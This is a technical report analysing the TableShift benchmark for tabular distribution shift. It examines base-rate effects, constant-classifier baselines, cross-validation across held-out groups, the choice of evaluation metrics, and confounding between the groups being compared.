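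Clinical researchers have also learned to be wary of a single test. De Winkel and colleagues took an existing model that predicts how well patients recover from a burst aneurysm and tested it on each of their 14 studies after refitting it on the other 13. They measured the c-statistic, the chance that the model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient with a bad outcome than for one with a good outcome. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

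The results averaged 0.74 but ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. Testing the model on only one study could have made it look useless or excellent, depending on the study.

The recovery model did not always do worse on the studies that looked more unusual. De Winkel and colleagues also trained a second model to tell each study's patients from everyone else's. It distinguished the 3,552 patients from one set of drug trials fairly easily, with a c-statistic of 0.82, yet the recovery model scored 0.76 on them. The 2,143 patients from another trial were harder to distinguish (0.70), but the recovery model scored only 0.68 on them. That trial had turned away 90% of the patients it screened, and those who remained were much alike, which makes it harder to rank them by risk.

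### Holding out each group in turn

The procedure that de Winkel and colleagues used is called internal-external cross-validation. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, recommend it for data that come from several hospitals, regions or studies. It works as follows:

1. Build the model on all the data. This is the version that doctors will use.
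2. Leave out one group and repeat every step of model building on the rest, including any choice of inputs or settings.
3. Test the resulting model on the omitted group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each group has been left out once.
5. Combine the results into an average and an estimate of how much performance varies between groups.

The last step usually relies on a random-effects model. If a_k is the measured performance on group k, then

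a_k = μ + u_k + e_k

where μ is the average over groups, u_k is the true difference between group k and that average, and e_k is the random error from testing on a limited number of people. The variance of u_k, written τ², measures how much groups really differ.

A single held-out group gives only one value of a_k, which is not enough to estimate τ². The standard errors in TableShift describe only the random error, e_k.

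Two medical examples show how much τ² matters. Collins and colleagues describe a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will get worse, built from 74,944 people in nine regions of the UK. When its developers left out each region in turn, the c-statistic stayed between 0.75 and 0.77, so holding out any one region would have given almost the same result. For the aneurysm model, about 92% of the variation in the c-statistic reflected real differences between studies. A rough calculation from the published average and its confidence interval suggests that the c-statistic in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere from 0.57 to 0.91.

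Small groups can exaggerate the variation in results. In *Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy*, a study of dialysis patients, results for four held-out centres ranged from 0.462 to 0.789, but each centre had only 70 to 100 patients. The random-effects model is meant to separate random error from real differences, though four small centres provide little data for doing so.

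Collins and colleagues warn researchers not to keep splitting the data until a model looks good. Gardner and colleagues did the reverse in TableShift: they kept trying splits to find the largest gap. The results they discarded would have shown whether the chosen group was typical. For instance, publishing all ten regional gaps for the food stamps task would have shown how the −2.39 points for East South Central compared with the other regions.

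With ten held-out regions, the procedure would require ten times as much training. It also needs enough groups to be informative. A yes-or-no attribute such as disability allows only two rounds, one of which would train on disabled people and test on everyone else. The tutoring data have plenty of schools, and researchers have worked with comparable numbers of groups before. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* cites a heart-failure study with 871,687 people from 225 general practices.

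Even holding out every group in turn tests a model only on the kinds of group in the data. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* cautions that leaving out each medical centre in turn does not guarantee that a model will work in a different care setting or for a population that none of the centres served.

Collins and colleagues advise against reserving one region for testing while developing a clinical model, because it wastes data that could have improved the model. This objection is weaker for TableShift, because its purpose is to compare methods and nobody will treat patients with its models. The concern about relying on a single group applies to both clinical models and TableShift.

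### The case for real groups

Many of the stated reasons only loosely match the splits they are meant to justify, but there are still good arguments for using real groups. The main one is that real groups already differ, whereas a researcher who alters data to create a shift has to decide what changes and by how much, and may leave out the most important differences. De Winkel and colleagues suggest that differences in treatment and small differences in how studies define or measure an input can seriously damage a model's predictions, and few people designing an artificial shift would think of all these.

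TableShift has only part of this advantage. Southerners and northerners do differ, but both answered the same survey, conducted with the same methods. Moving a model between organizations would usually bring differences in record-keeping too. The held-out groups are also real, but they are missing from the training data only because Gardner and colleagues deleted their rows.

Holding out real groups is also informative when the dataset is very large. Steyerberg, in *Validation in prediction research*, points out that with more than 100,000 cases of the outcome and fewer than 100 inputs, overfitting has a negligible effect on a model's average performance. Testing on randomly chosen rows then adds little to what the training data already showed, and it is more interesting to test how performance varies between groups.

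The other argument is that harm to a particular group matters in itself, and an overall average can hide it. Suppose a developer trains the public insurance model without disabled people and then uses it for everyone. If 15% of the users are disabled, as in the data, overall accuracy will be lower than the developer's ID test suggested by

0.15 × 14.46 ≈ 2.2 percentage points

A loss of 2.2 points might not worry anyone. For disabled people, the loss is more than six times as large.

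This is a strong reason to report accuracy for each group, but doing so does not require holding the group out of training. Collins and colleagues urge researchers to check performance by sex, ethnic group and other characteristics for models built on all the available data. Holding a group out tests only how the model performs on that group when its developers had no data on it. To find out how much of the harm comes from the missing data, one would need to train the model with and without the group and compare both versions on the same people.

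### Race as a domain

Race is the most contentious of the attributes used to split the data. The notation assigns each domain its own distribution, P_d, which can make a racial category look like a natural population with a fixed relation between its members' characteristics and their health. In the diabetes data, the categories are based on what respondents told a telephone interviewer. A survey in another country would offer different options, which might place the same people in different domains.

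The held-out group makes this problem worse because it combines Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American people, among others, whose only shared trait is that they are not non-Hispanic white. Gardner and colleagues cite official figures showing that every other reported group has a higher risk of diabetes than non-Hispanic white people, but those groups may still differ from one another. The gap of −4.48 points is an average over all of them and could hide a large drop for one group and none for another.

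The split also doesn't show what about race matters. Gardner and colleagues mention differences in risk factors, genetics, responses to medication and quality of treatment. Access to doctors could matter too, since the survey asks whether people have ever been told they have diabetes, and people who rarely see a doctor are less likely to have been told. Someone who treats race as the explanation might look for a biological difference when the problem is missed diagnoses.

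The best defence of the split is that health research has excluded people along racial lines. If studies have recruited too few Black and Hispanic people, a test that ignores race cannot show how that affects a model's predictions for them. This justifies using race to record who was left out, without assuming that race explains why the model fails. It is also a reason to report results separately for each group, and a held-out sample of 233,000 people is large enough to do so for all but the smallest groups.

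## Base rates, group difficulty and the size of the accuracy drop

A model can be less accurate on a held-out group because something it learned does not apply there, or because the right answer is harder to guess in that group. TableShift's childhood lead task is the clearest example of the second cause.

In the ID test set for that task, 2.9% of the children have a high level of lead in their blood, compared with 8.0% in the held-out group of poorer children. A rule that answers "no" for every child is therefore right 97.1% of the time on the ID test set and 92.0% of the time on the OOD test set. Gardner and colleagues tested twelve models on this task, including tree ensembles and several kinds of neural network, and all twelve had these same two accuracies. The OOD test set contains about 920 children with high lead levels, and the models evidently identified almost none of them.

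The published gap of −5.12 points is therefore just the difference between two base rates. It can't show whether a family's questionnaire answers relate to a child's lead level in the same way for rich and poor families, because the models barely used the answers.

### What a constant classifier loses

A constant classifier predicts the majority label of the training groups for every row. It has learned no relation between inputs and outcome that could fail on a new group, so any drop in its accuracy comes only from a difference in base rates.

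The sepsis task shows almost the same pattern as the lead task. A classifier that always predicts "no" scores 98.8% on the ID test set and 92.5% on the OOD test set, and eleven of the twelve models match both figures. LightGBM does slightly better on the OOD test set, with 92.8%. In the home-equity task, eight of the twelve models match the constant classifier's scores of 74.5% on the ID test set and 43.1% on the OOD test set. LightGBM, whose scores were used to calculate the published gap, does worse than the constant classifier on both test sets.

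Some models predict the same class for every example, even on tasks where other models learn something useful. On the public insurance task, Label Group DRO, a method meant to protect against changes in the base rate, has an accuracy of 77.6% in-distribution and 36.4% on the held-out group, a gap of −41.2 points. These are exactly the constant classifier's scores. XGBoost's gap on the same task is about −14.5 points.

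The table below compares the constant classifier's results with the published gaps for all 15 tasks. The constant classifier's figures do not appear in the paper and are calculated from the base rates Gardner and colleagues publish for each test set. Accuracies are percentages and gaps are percentage points.

| Task | Constant answer | Constant, ID | Constant, OOD | Constant's gap | Published gap |
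|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public health insurance | No | 77.6 | 36.4 | −41.2 | −14.5 |
| Home-equity credit | No | 74.5 | 43.1 | −31.4 | −22.6 |
| Tutoring | Yes | 69.5 | 43.7 | −25.8 | −34.5 |
| College completion | No | 87.3 | 68.9 | −18.4 | −11.2 |
| Hypertension | No | 59.8 | 41.6 | −18.2 | −4.4 |
| Hospital readmission | No | 58.4 | 50.6 | −7.8 | −5.9 |
| Income | No | 67.9 | 60.2 | −7.7 | −1.3 |
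| Sepsis | No | 98.8 | 92.5 | −6.3 | −6.1 |
| Intensive-care length of stay | No | 60.2 | 54.4 | −5.8 | −3.4 |
| Childhood lead | No | 97.1 | 92.0 | −5.1 | −5.1 |
| Voting | Yes | 80.4 | 75.4 | −5.0 | −2.6 |
| Diabetes | No | 87.3 | 82.6 | −4.7 | −4.5 |
| Intensive-care mortality | No | 91.5 | 87.6 | −3.9 | −6.3 |
| Food stamps | No | 80.9 | 78.0 | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| Unemployment | No | 96.6 | 94.8 | −1.8 | −1.3 |

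The constant classifier's accuracy drops on every task. The drop is larger than the published model's on twelve tasks, the same on the lead task, and smaller only on tutoring and on intensive-care mortality.

All 15 base rates move in the unfavourable direction. If the majority answer were equally likely to be more or less common in a held-out group, the chance of this would be about 1 in 33,000. One likely reason is the selection rule, since a search for splits on which accuracy falls will tend to find groups in which the usual answer is less often right. Many of the held-out groups are also poorer, sicker or less educated than the training groups, so illness, unemployment and missed payments are likely to be more common among them. Where the outcome is very rare in training, as with sepsis at 1.2%, the base rate has little room to fall.

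### How much the base rate can explain

To see what the comparison proves, we can write accuracy in terms of two rates. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the model labels "yes", and specificity is the share of negative cases that it labels "no". If π is the base rate,

accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity

Suppose that the base rate changes from π_P in the training groups to π_Q in the held-out group, while sensitivity and specificity stay the same. That is what happens under strict label shift. The shift gap is then

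shift gap = (π_Q − π_P) × (sensitivity − specificity)

For example, a model might recognise 50% of positive cases and 90% of negative ones. If the base rate rises from 20% to 40%, its accuracy falls from 82% to 74%, even though it recognises each kind of case as well as before. A model that always predicts "no" is the extreme case, with a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1. If a model's sensitivity and specificity are equal, a change in the base rate alone doesn't affect its accuracy. In the invented label-shift example at the start of this report, accuracy rose by a point because the rule's sensitivity (75%) was higher than its specificity (67%).

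The formula implies that strict label shift can never produce a gap larger than the constant classifier's, because sensitivity and specificity cannot differ by more than 1. In the tutoring task, the published gap is 8.7 points larger than the constant's, so something besides the base rate must have changed. The same is true of intensive-care mortality, where the model lost 6.3 points and the constant lost 3.9, but the evidence there is weaker because the ID test set contains only about 76 deaths.

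The comparison proves less when the published gap is smaller than the constant predictor's. On hypertension, a model with a sensitivity of 53% and a specificity of 78% in both groups would get LightGBM's scores of 67.8% and 63.4%, so the whole gap could come from the difference in base rates. But the model might also be better at recognising hypertension in heavier people than in thinner ones and worse at ruling it out, with the two differences partly cancelling out. Gardner and colleagues publish accuracies but not sensitivities or specificities, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

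With those two rates for the held-out group, a researcher could estimate what accuracy would be if the group had the training base rate:

adjusted OOD accuracy = π_P × sensitivity_Q + (1 − π_P) × specificity_Q

Any gap that remained would have to come from a change in how well the model recognises each kind of case.

Without the rates, a rougher check is to compare each model with the best constant answer for the group it is tested on. For hospital readmission, LightGBM's accuracy falls by 6 points from the ID test set to the OOD test set, but its lead over the best constant grows from 7.4 points to 9.2. In the tutoring task, the best constant for the held-out schools is to always predict a wrong answer, which is right 56.3% of the time. LightGBM beats the best constant by 24.1 points on the ID test set and by 2.8 points on the held-out schools. Almost nothing it learned seems to carry over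 to those schools, though part of the loss may come from testing on new pupils. The check is rough because a model has more room to improve on a constant that is right half the time than on one that is right 97% of the time.

### TableShift's label-shift result

Gardner and colleagues looked for a link between base rates and gaps across the whole benchmark. They measured the change in the base rate as a squared difference:

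Δ_y = (π_P − π_Q)²

Across tasks and models, the correlation between the change in the base rate (Δ_y) and the size of the accuracy gap was about 0.7. They conclude that base-rate changes are important for understanding shifts in tabular data and suggest that better methods for handling these changes might reduce the gaps.

The constant-classifier table supports the same conclusion. Across the 15 tasks, the correlation between the constant's gap and the published gap is 0.73, but it falls to about 0.2 without the four tasks whose base rates change most: public insurance, home-equity credit, tutoring and college completion. Leaving out extreme cases weakens most correlations, and eleven tasks are too few for a precise estimate. Still, the evidence that larger base-rate changes go with larger gaps comes mostly from those four tasks.

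Part of the correlation also follows from arithmetic. When a model has collapsed to predicting a constant, its accuracy gap equals the difference in base rates, whatever else differs between the groups. All 12 models on childhood lead, eight on home-equity credit and 11 of the 17 on intensive-care mortality collapsed in this way. They add points to the correlation but no evidence about why a model that uses its inputs loses accuracy.

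The paper's table of shift measures also appears to swap two values. It gives a Δ_y of 0.0332 for diabetes and 0.0022 for hypertension, but the published base rates imply the reverse. The error makes almost no difference to the correlation.

Gardner and colleagues also fitted a linear regression that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy and Δ_y. They report an R² (the share of variation the regression explains) of 0.993 in one place and 0.996 in another. Taken at face value, this would mean that the base rate and ID accuracy explain nearly all the variation in accuracy on held-out groups.

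The main problem is that the regression pools very different tasks. Sepsis is so rare that nearly any model will be more than 90% accurate on both the ID and OOD test sets, while a model that predicts hospital readmission will be right about 60% of the time. You can therefore roughly predict a result's OOD accuracy from its task alone. These differences between tasks improve the fit of a regression on ID accuracy, although they have nothing to do with why accuracy falls on a new group.

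In the published results for the 15 baseline models, ID accuracy has a correlation of 0.81 with OOD accuracy, the same figure that Gardner and colleagues report for all their models. A regression of OOD accuracy on both ID accuracy and Δ_y has an R² of 0.80. When the same two variables are used to predict the gap between ID and OOD accuracy, R² falls to 0.43.

An R² of 0.80 is still well short of 0.99, probably because the published regression has no intercept. R² normally compares a regression's errors with those from always predicting the average, but for a regression without an intercept, software often compares them with the errors from predicting zero. No model in the benchmark has an accuracy near zero, so almost any sensible prediction will have a high R² when calculated this way. For the 15 baseline models, a regression without an intercept has an R² of 0.99, and even predicting that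 OOD accuracy always equals ID accuracy gives 0.975.

The benchmark has more than 200 pairs of ID and OOD accuracies, but all the models on a task share the same held-out group and the same change in base rate. The effective sample size for studying what makes one held-out group harder than another is therefore much closer to 15 than to 200.

### What other metrics remove

One response to these problems is to use a metric that is less sensitive to the base rate. Three common choices are:

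- **Balanced accuracy**, the average of sensitivity and specificity.
- **ROC-AUC**, another name for the c-statistic, which depends only on how a model ranks people by risk.
- **Calibration**, how closely predicted risks match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the people to whom it gives a 30% risk will have the outcome.

van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, explains how two of these metrics respond to different shifts. ROC-AUC depends on the distribution of the inputs within each class, p(x|y), so it stays the same when only the proportion of positive cases changes. Calibration depends on p(y|x), so a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated when only the mix of inputs changes, as long as the new group contains no kinds of people that were missing from the training data.

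In one of van Amsterdam's simulations, a doctor diagnoses a disease from a single test result. Results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for healthy people and on 1 for people with the disease. In a screening programme, 20% of the people tested have the disease, and in a hospital, 50% do. The best rule for the screening programme is to diagnose the disease when the result is above about 1.89. The table shows what happens when the hospital uses this rule unchanged.

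| | Screening, 20% ill | Hospital, 50% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a constant "no" | 80% | 50% |
| Accuracy of the model | 81.4% | 57.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| ROC-AUC | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| True risk when the model predicts 50% | 50% | 80% |

Accuracy falls by 23.5 points, although the disease affects test results in exactly the same way in both places. Balanced accuracy and ROC-AUC do not change, but calibration does. A result that meant a 50% risk in the screening programme means an 80% risk in the hospital.

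The results are quite different when the mix of patients changes but the relation between inputs and outcome does not. In another part of the simulation, a general practice and a hospital have the same average risk of the outcome, one third, but the hospital's patients are more alike. Although the model stays perfectly calibrated, its ROC-AUC falls from about 0.65 at the practice to 0.61 at the hospital because people with similar risks are harder to rank. A drop in ROC-AUC, like a drop in accuracy, therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned something that fails in the new group. Balanced accuracy has the same weakness, and it also depends on the cut-off.

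van Amsterdam argues that one can often predict which metric will hold steady. Prognosis usually means predicting an effect from its causes, such as a heart attack from age and cholesterol. If the groups differ only in those causes, calibration should be stable. Diagnosis usually means working back from effects, such as symptoms, to a cause. If the groups differ only in how common the disease is, ROC-AUC should be stable.

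To test this, van Amsterdam reanalysed 1,170 tests of 342 heart-disease models on new patients. The relative change in ROC-AUC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, which fits the theory. However, only 16 of those tests involved diagnostic models, and the prediction about calibration remains untested because there was no suitable data.

The argument is also hard to apply to TableShift, because most of its tasks use both causes and effects of the outcome as features. The diabetes task, for example, uses diet and exercise, which can affect whether someone develops diabetes, and heart disease and stroke, which can result from it. Neither metric is guaranteed to be stable for a model that uses both.

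Van Amsterdam warns that when a model's ROC-AUC and calibration both hold steady on a held-out group, it may mean only that the two groups were too similar to test whether the model carries over. One metric changing as expected while the other holds steady is better evidence that it does.

Removing the effect of the base rate can also hide harm. If a lead-screening model predicts "no" for everyone, it misses 29 of every 1,000 better-off children tested and 80 of every 1,000 poor children tested. Its balanced accuracy is 50% in both groups, so the gap is zero. That fairly describes what the model has learned, but a health department would also need to know how many more poor children it misses.

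### Separating difficulty from transfer

Changing the metric accounts for differences in base rate, but groups can differ in difficulty for other reasons. One group's outcomes may depend more on luck, or the recorded columns may describe its members less well. To separate these differences from a failure to generalize, we need to know how well a model trained on the held-out group could predict that group's outcomes.

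Let P be the training groups and Q the held-out group. Let f_P be the model trained on P, and f_Q a model of the same type trained on labelled data from Q. The second model is the target-trained reference. If err_Q(f_P) means the error rate of f_P on Q, the increase in error splits into two parts:

err_Q(f_P) − err_P(f_P) = [err_Q(f_P) − err_Q(f_Q)] + [err_Q(f_Q) − err_P(f_P)]

The first bracketed term is the extra error on the held-out group that comes from training on other groups. The second is the difference in difficulty, which would remain even with a model made for the held-out group.

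In the screening example, the model's error rate rises from 18.6% in the screening programme to 42.1% in the hospital. A model trained on hospital patients would diagnose the disease whenever the test result was above 0.5, and its error rate would be 30.9%. Of the 23.5-point increase, 11.2 points are due to transfer and 12.3 points arise because the diagnosis is harder in the hospital, where guessing "no" is correct less often.

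Even the transfer cost in this example comes from the base rate. The screening model has learned the right relation between the disease and the test, but its cut-off is wrong for the hospital. Moving the cut-off would eliminate the transfer cost without retraining. A positive transfer cost therefore shows that the model could do better on the held-out group, but not that the outcome relates differently to the inputs there.

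TableShift includes no models trained on the held-out groups, but for one task the base rates alone give a lower limit on the accuracy lost by training on other groups. In the home-equity task, 56.9% of the held-out borrowers fell seriously behind on their payments, so predicting "yes" for all of them gives an error rate of 43.1%. A model trained on these borrowers should do at least that well. LightGBM's error rate on them is 57.9%, so at least 14.8 points of the published 22.6-point drop must come from training on other borrowers. For most of the other tasks, the published models beat the best constant prediction for the held-out group, so the calculation gives no useful limit.

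The reference can't show why a group is difficult. For instance, if poor families' questionnaires contain more mistakes, even a model trained on those families will make more errors, and the extra errors will count as difficulty. Better questions or more careful records might therefore reduce a large difference in difficulty where a different training method would not.

### References trained on the held-out group

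Koh and colleagues argue in WILDS that the usual comparison between an ID and an OOD test set does not isolate the effect of a shift, because it also changes the people or objects on which the model is tested. In their example, a model finds wheat heads in photographs of fields, and the training fields are in Europe while the test fields are in North America. Wheat heads are harder to pick out where the wheat grows more densely, so a model might do worse on the North American fields even if it had trained only on North American fields.

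They describe three comparisons that matter here:

- **Train-to-train** tests the model on new data from the training domains. This is the standard ID test, and the one that TableShift uses.
- **Test-to-test** trains a second model entirely on data from the test domains and compares the two models on the same test set. The difference between them is the transfer cost.
- **Mixed-to-test** trains the second model on a mixture of data from the training and test domains, and again compares the two models on the test domains.

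A fair test-to-test comparison needs as much training data from the test domains as from the training domains. Otherwise the reference model will do worse because it was trained on fewer examples. None of the ten WILDS datasets has enough test-domain data, so Koh and colleagues do not use this comparison. For four datasets they use mixed-to-test, typically replacing some of the original training examples with test-domain examples so that the total stays about the same.

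On the wheat task, the model trained on the mixture scored 63.3% on the test fields, compared with 49.6% for the model trained without any data from those fields. Both models were tested on the same domains, so harder photographs can't explain the 13.7-point difference. On another task, classifying land use from satellite images, training on the mixture raised accuracy in the worst-performing region from 32.3% to 48.6%. These results strongly suggest that many of the WILDS drops are real failures to generalize.

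If anything, the mixed-to-test comparison understates the performance lost in transfer, because the reference model has to fit both the training and test domains instead of only the test domains. Koh and colleagues also chose the models' settings to suit OOD data, which makes their gaps slightly smaller.

WILDS accepts the train-to-train comparison when there are many domains and the held-out ones are chosen at random. Its wildlife task, for example, divides 323 cameras at random, so the test cameras should be about as difficult as the training cameras. This reasoning doesn't extend to most TableShift tasks. Borrowers with low risk scores, for instance, are unlikely to be as predictable as borrowers with high ones.

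Training a reference model on the held-out group would be practical for much of TableShift. The held-out groups for hypertension and public insurance, for example, are big enough to train a reference and still leave a large test set. Tutoring and college completion, two of the tasks with the largest gaps, are harder to check because they have few held-out rows. A researcher could make the comparison fairer by cutting the original training set to the size of the reference model's, but the result would then apply to a much weaker model than the published one.

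### Relative regret

Liu and colleagues use a target-trained reference in WhyShift, but they express the transfer cost as a ratio. Relative regret is

relative regret = err_Q(f_P) / err_Q(f_Q) − 1

where f_Q is the best model of the chosen type for the held-out group. A value of 0 means that training on the target would not have helped, and a value of 100% means that the transferred model makes twice as many errors as it needs to. In the screening example, relative regret is 42.1/30.9 − 1, or about 36%.

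They first applied it to the kinds of demographic split common in fairness research. They defined groups by sex and race, trained XGBoost on the largest group and tested it on the smallest. In the Adult data, for example, they trained the model on white men and tested it on non-white women. They did the same with BRFSS, the income and public insurance tasks from the American Community Survey, and COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants used to predict reoffending.

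Relative regret was small for all five. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the relation between inputs and outcome is largely the same across these groups. For comparison, they chose seven other shifts to cover a wide range of regret, such as training on taxi journeys in New York and testing on journeys in Bogotá, or training on incomes in California and testing on incomes in Puerto Rico.

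This result gives some reason to doubt that demographic groups must be hard cases for a model. It is also consistent with TableShift's diabetes task, which splits BRFSS data by race. The published gap on that task is −4.5 points and the constant classifier's is −4.7, so much of the drop may come from a difference in difficulty between the groups. However, the two splits define their groups differently.

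A low regret can overstate how well a model transfers. The target in these splits is always the smallest group, so the reference may have relatively little data to learn from, and a weak reference lowers the regret.

The other reason is that this version of regret counts only right and wrong answers. Suppose that 5% of people in the training group and 20% of people in the held-out group have a disease, and that the recorded inputs don't help predict who has it within either group. The best answer is "no" for everyone in both groups, so a model trained on either group makes the same predictions and relative regret is zero. Yet people with identical inputs are four times as likely to have the disease in the held-out group, which is a large Y|X shift. Low regret therefore shows that the model's yes-or-no decisions carry over, but the underlying risks may still be very different.

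Relative regret can also make small differences look large when errors are rare. If a sepsis model has an error rate of 7.5% on the held-out hours and a target-trained reference has one of 5%, relative regret is 50%, although the error rates differ by only 2.5 points. The same difference would give a relative regret of about 6% if the error rates were 42.5% and 40%. It is therefore best to report both error rates along with the ratio.

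## What else differs between the groups

Comparing a model with one trained on the held-out group shows how much accuracy it loses by training on other groups, but not which difference between the groups is responsible. Splitting the data by one column also separates people by everything correlated with that column.

Other differences between the groups are easy to overlook when both come from the same dataset. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for trajectory prediction (forecasting where moving objects will go), sorts existing recordings by a chosen characteristic and holds out the extreme ones. It states that this keeps format and quality fixed, "making the induced shift the only variation". With groups of people, that shift includes differences in age, income, illness and local laws, as well as in the attribute used to split them.

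### Region, education and body mass

Regions differ in wealth. In 2024, poverty was higher in the South and lower in the Northeast and West, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *New state income and poverty data show a strong economy in 2024*. State rates ranged from 7.2% in New Hampshire to 18.7% in Louisiana. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of how to detect harmful shifts, splits American Community Survey data by state and lists industry mix and education level as differences between states. Policy also differs between states. Gardner and colleagues themselves call differences in food stamp programs a confounder, meaning a factor that affects both the inputs and the outcome.

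Income also varies widely within a region. The voting task's South includes Mississippi, which had the lowest median household income of any state in 2025, at $59,346. It also includes Maryland ($107,700) and the District of Columbia ($109,505), which were among the richest places in the country (Marsden, 2026, *Map shows household income for every state*).

The held-out group in the diabetes task's race split also mixes higher-income and lower-income groups. Marsden gives a median household income of $90,931 for non-Hispanic white households, the training group. The held-out group combines Asian households, at $122,161, with Hispanic households, at $76,206, and Black households, at $59,022. Household income is one of the task's inputs, so compared with the training group, this input tends to be higher for some held-out groups and lower for others.

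The education split holds out adults who did not finish high school, who are more likely than other Americans to be Hispanic, born abroad and low-income. The training group includes both people with only a high-school diploma and college graduates. The U.S. Census Bureau's *America Counts* reports that the income gap between those two groups widened from 2004 to 2024.

Body mass is also correlated with other causes of high blood pressure. Heavier people are more likely to have diabetes, and obesity is more common among Black Americans than among white Americans. But obesity becomes less common in old age, so the heavier people in the hypertension task are probably somewhat younger than the thinner ones. Since blood pressure tends to rise with age, this age difference would make the gap in hypertension between the groups smaller than weight alone would produce.

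### Medicare and age

The insurance split in the length-of-stay task is largely an age split. According to KFF's *Medicare 101*, 61 million of the 68 million people on Medicare are 65 or over. Nearly everyone that age has Medicare, so a training set of patients with other insurance contains few older people.

Medicare members under 65, who mostly qualify through disability, are very different from older members. The Medicare Rights Center (2016) reported that they made up 16% of all members and were more likely than older members to be Black and to have an income below $20,000. They also need more care. Average spending in 2023 was $26,781 on a member under 65 and $13,334 on one aged 65 to 74, according to *A Data Book* (2026) from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

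A drop in accuracy on Medicare patients could come from old age, disability, or the illnesses that go with either. The held-out group in the mortality task is more mixed because it also includes Medicaid patients, who have low incomes and may be any age.

### Where the splitting attribute sits among the causes

What a split changes depends partly on how the splitting attribute is related to the outcome. The table gives four possibilities, with base rates from the two published test sets.

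| Role of the attribute | Example | p(x) | p(y) | p(y\|x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of the outcome | Body mass and hypertension | Changes for inputs linked to body mass | Rises from 40% to 58% | Changes if body mass is not an input |
| Marker for unrecorded causes | Region and voting | Usually changes | Falls from 80% to 75%, but could have risen | Changes if those causes matter among people with the same answers |
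| Consequence of other inputs | Admission source and readmission | Changes | Rises from 42% to 49% | Stays the same if the inputs record every shared cause |
| Score built to predict the outcome | Risk estimate and credit repayment | Changes sharply | Rises from 26% to 57% | Stays the same if the score adds nothing to the other inputs |

Body mass contributes to hypertension, but it isn't among the risk factors that Gardner and colleagues list as inputs for that task. If the model doesn't get it as an input, the extra risk that comes with weight counts as a Y|X shift, as the effect of disability would in the public insurance task if the disability column were withheld.

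A region like the South is a marker for other influences on voting, such as registration rules or how close the local contest is, which the survey may not record. We cannot predict the direction of the change from the region, and two regions may differ for quite different reasons.

**A consequence.** How a patient enters a hospital depends on how ill they are and whether they have a regular doctor, among other things. Suppose the inputs recorded everything that affected both the admission source and the chance of readmission, and the source itself had no effect on readmission. Knowing the source would then add nothing to the prediction:

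p(y|x, d) = p(y|x)

Holding out emergency patients is unlikely to produce a pure covariate shift. Gardner and colleagues note that admission source can be correlated with income, which the hospital records do not include. If poorer patients arrive through the emergency room more often and also return more often, p(y|x) differs between emergency patients and the rest.

The sepsis split is similar. Patients still in intensive care after 47 hours have neither died nor recovered enough to leave, so the split selects them by the course of their illness.

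The outside risk estimate in the home-equity task is meant to separate borrowers who repay from those who don't, so if it works at all, dividing borrowers by it must change the base rate. The split also removes from the training data the credit histories that most clearly signal trouble, leaving the model less variation to learn from. Whether p(y|x) changes depends on what the outside company knew. If it used information missing from the other columns, two borrowers with otherwise identical records but different scores would have different risks.

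### Two mechanisms behind one drop

Different causes can produce the same drop in performance. In this invented example, a model makes more mistakes on old people than on young people, and it is tested on two held-out groups.

| | Share young | Error on young people | Error on old people | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training groups | 80% | 10% | 30% | 14% |
| Held-out group A | 20% | 10% | 30% | 26% |
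| Held-out group B | 80% | 25% | 30% | 26% |

The error rate rises by 12 points in both cases. In group A, the model is as accurate as before at each age, but the group has more old people. Training on more old people could help if the model does badly on them because it has seen too few, but it will help little if their outcomes are harder to predict.

In group B the age mix is the same as in training, but the model does much worse on young people. Extra rows from the training groups can't show how young people in group B differ, so a developer would need labelled data from group B. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) lists changes in measurement error, behaviour and unrecorded confounders as causes of shifts in p(y|x), and warns that new labels may be necessary when existing training data are no longer useful. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026)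 concludes that reweighting and similar methods can partly correct for changes in p(x) or p(y), but cannot guarantee good results when p(y|x) changes.

A breakdown by age distinguishes group A from group B here only because the data include age. Without that column, group A would look like a group whose members had become harder to predict. Group B may look that way only because the breakdown omits another variable. Its young people might differ from those in training only in income. A breakdown by age and income would then show that the mix had changed.

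### Hidden confounding

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Shift Happens* that unrecorded factors usually cause real distribution shifts, and they focus on hidden confounders. For instance, a state's economic policy might affect both household income and who receives food stamps. If the policy differs between groups, p(x), p(y), p(x|y) and p(y|x) can all change at once.

A model fitted to data from several groups can get the direction of a relationship wrong when a hidden factor differs between them. In one simulation, the outcome rises with an input inside every group, but a hidden factor gives the groups with higher inputs lower outcomes, so a single line fitted to all the data slopes downwards. Adding summary statistics for each group, such as the mean and spread of its inputs, recovers the right direction. Adding a proxy, a recorded variable that carries information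 about the hidden factor, improves the predictions further.

The researchers measured all four kinds of change on eight TableShift tasks to look for hidden confounding in real data. They used mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If E is the group a row belongs to, I(Y;E) measures the change in base rates and I(Y;E|X) measures Y|X shift. Each quantity is zero if there is no change. Every estimate was significantly above zero on all eight tasks, which they took as a sign of hidden confounding.

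The published sizes cannot be right, however. A yes-or-no outcome contains at most one bit of information, so I(Y;E|X) cannot exceed 1. Seven of the eight published values lie between 1.88 and 2.13. The four quantities also have to satisfy an identity:

I(Y;E|X) = I(Y;E) + I(X;E|Y) − I(X;E)

For hypertension, the right-hand side is 0.183 + 0.090 − 0.037 = 0.236, but the published value of the left-hand side is 1.883. Across the eight tasks, the identity gives values from about 0.02 to 0.42.

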